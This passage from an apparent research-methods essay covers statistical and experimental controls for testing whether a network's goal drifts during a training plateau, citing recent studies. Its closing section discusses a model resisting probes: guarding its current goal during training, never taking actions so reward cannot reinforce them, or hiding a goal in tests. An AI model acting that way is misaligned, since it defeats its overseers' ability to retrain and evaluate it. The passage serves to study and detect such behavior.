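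The comparison has to treat each network as one observation. The four treated copies of a network share its history up to the early checkpoint, so they belong to the same observation. Truong similarly treats two runs with the same starting weights and batches as one unit. The simplest method, the sign test, counts how many networks have a higher success rate at the late checkpoint. If all six of six networks do, the two-sided p-value is 0.031. With ten networks, nine are enough to bring the p-value below 0.05 (0.021), but eight are not (0.11).

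A pattern that is clear in one run can disappear in others. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection in RSSM World Models* (2026) studies networks that learn to predict an environment so that an agent can train inside the prediction. A correlation reported from a single run in an earlier version of the paper did not hold in other runs. In five of eight runs that differed only in random seed, the agent's performance collapsed while the loss on held-out data kept improving. With the same seed and data, one run collapsed on one model of graphics card but not on another. Probes for early and late checkpoints should therefore use the same hardware.

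The experimenter should also choose the main comparison in advance, because with several treatments, goals and probes, at least one comparison is likely to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Claiming that drift has no effect requires a confidence interval for the difference that excludes any effect large enough to matter, not just a p-value above 0.05.

### Other explanations for a nearer goal

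Even a clear difference between early and late checkpoints could have causes other than drift.

The copy trained without batch noise is the main control for hidden progress, meaning slow learning during the plateau, because it follows the average gradient. If its success rate rises as much as the ordinary copy's, noise is not needed to explain the change. Progress measures can support this conclusion where they exist.

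The late checkpoint may learn everything faster, including the target goal. To check this, an experimenter can test several unrelated goals that are about equally hard to teach from the early checkpoint. If all of them are easier to teach from the late checkpoint, a general change in learning speed is the better explanation. It also helps to time a narrow task separately from the broader change. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learned to write insecure code, and some became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven combinations of model and seed that became misaligned, a checkpoint had reached at least 90 percent of the coding skill before the misalignment appeared. If a late checkpoint learns the narrow task at the old speed but adopts the broader goal sooner, faster learning does not explain the difference.

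Loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning new tasks, could cause the opposite problem by hiding real movement toward the goal. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports severe loss after abrupt task changes and much less after gradual ones. Probes usually change the task abruptly, so the family of probes should include one that mixes in the new data gradually.

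A change in learning speed can also be mistaken for a change in where training ends up. *Grokking* is a delayed jump in performance on new examples after a network has fitted its training data. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) examines interventions at different times before this jump. As the interventions came later, the loss barrier between the altered and unaltered networks shrank toward zero, so late interventions mainly changed when the jump happened rather than where training ended up. A similar check is to give the early checkpoint a much larger budget. If it then reaches networks with the same goal, and no loss barrier separates them from the networks reached from the late checkpoint, the plateau probably changed only the learning speed.

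**General fragility.** A late checkpoint may be easier to disturb in every way, as Springer and colleagues found in models with longer pretraining. To test for this, an experimenter can add random noise of a fixed size and, separately, fine-tune on harmless data, then measure how much each raises the loss on ordinary inputs. Two checkpoints are not enough to establish a trend. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) applies the same tiny changes to ten checkpoints of a small language model. At a sensitive checkpoint, they altered the next update by almost its full length, compared with under 4 percent at a stable one. By the study's main measure, sensitivity was highest at step 2,000 and lowest at step 4,000, so it did not simply grow with training. Disturbing the optimizer's running averages gave the same pattern as disturbing the weights. The loss was still falling throughout.

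**Leakage of the target.** The training data may contain examples or descriptions of the goal, and the late checkpoint has been trained on more of them. This is hard to avoid in language models. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that changing how pretraining text portrays AI affects how aligned a model is, even after later training. In a small game, the experimenter can invent a goal that never occurs in the data, such as preferring objects with an arbitrary combination of shape and color. Moving a copy's parameters by hand is another control, because the copy is trained on no further examples except those used to keep its outputs constant.

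**Resistance to the probe.** A model that understands it is in training might act to keep its current goal, which would make other goals look farther away than they are. *The goal guarding hypothesis* discusses the idea that a model's goal could stop changing once the model pursues reward effectively, because any other goal would then earn less. The idea works best if the goal occupies a separate "slot" in the network, but real networks may not be built that way. Small networks in a simple game are very unlikely to resist deliberately. For a language model, the experimenter can compare probes that reward its own actions with probes that make it imitate fixed examples. A model can keep reward probes from reinforcing certain actions by never taking them, but it can't control which examples it must imitate. If the imitation loss falls normally and the goal still seems absent, the model may have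 learned to produce the examples without adopting the goal, or it may be hiding the goal in the test situations. Behavior alone may not show which.
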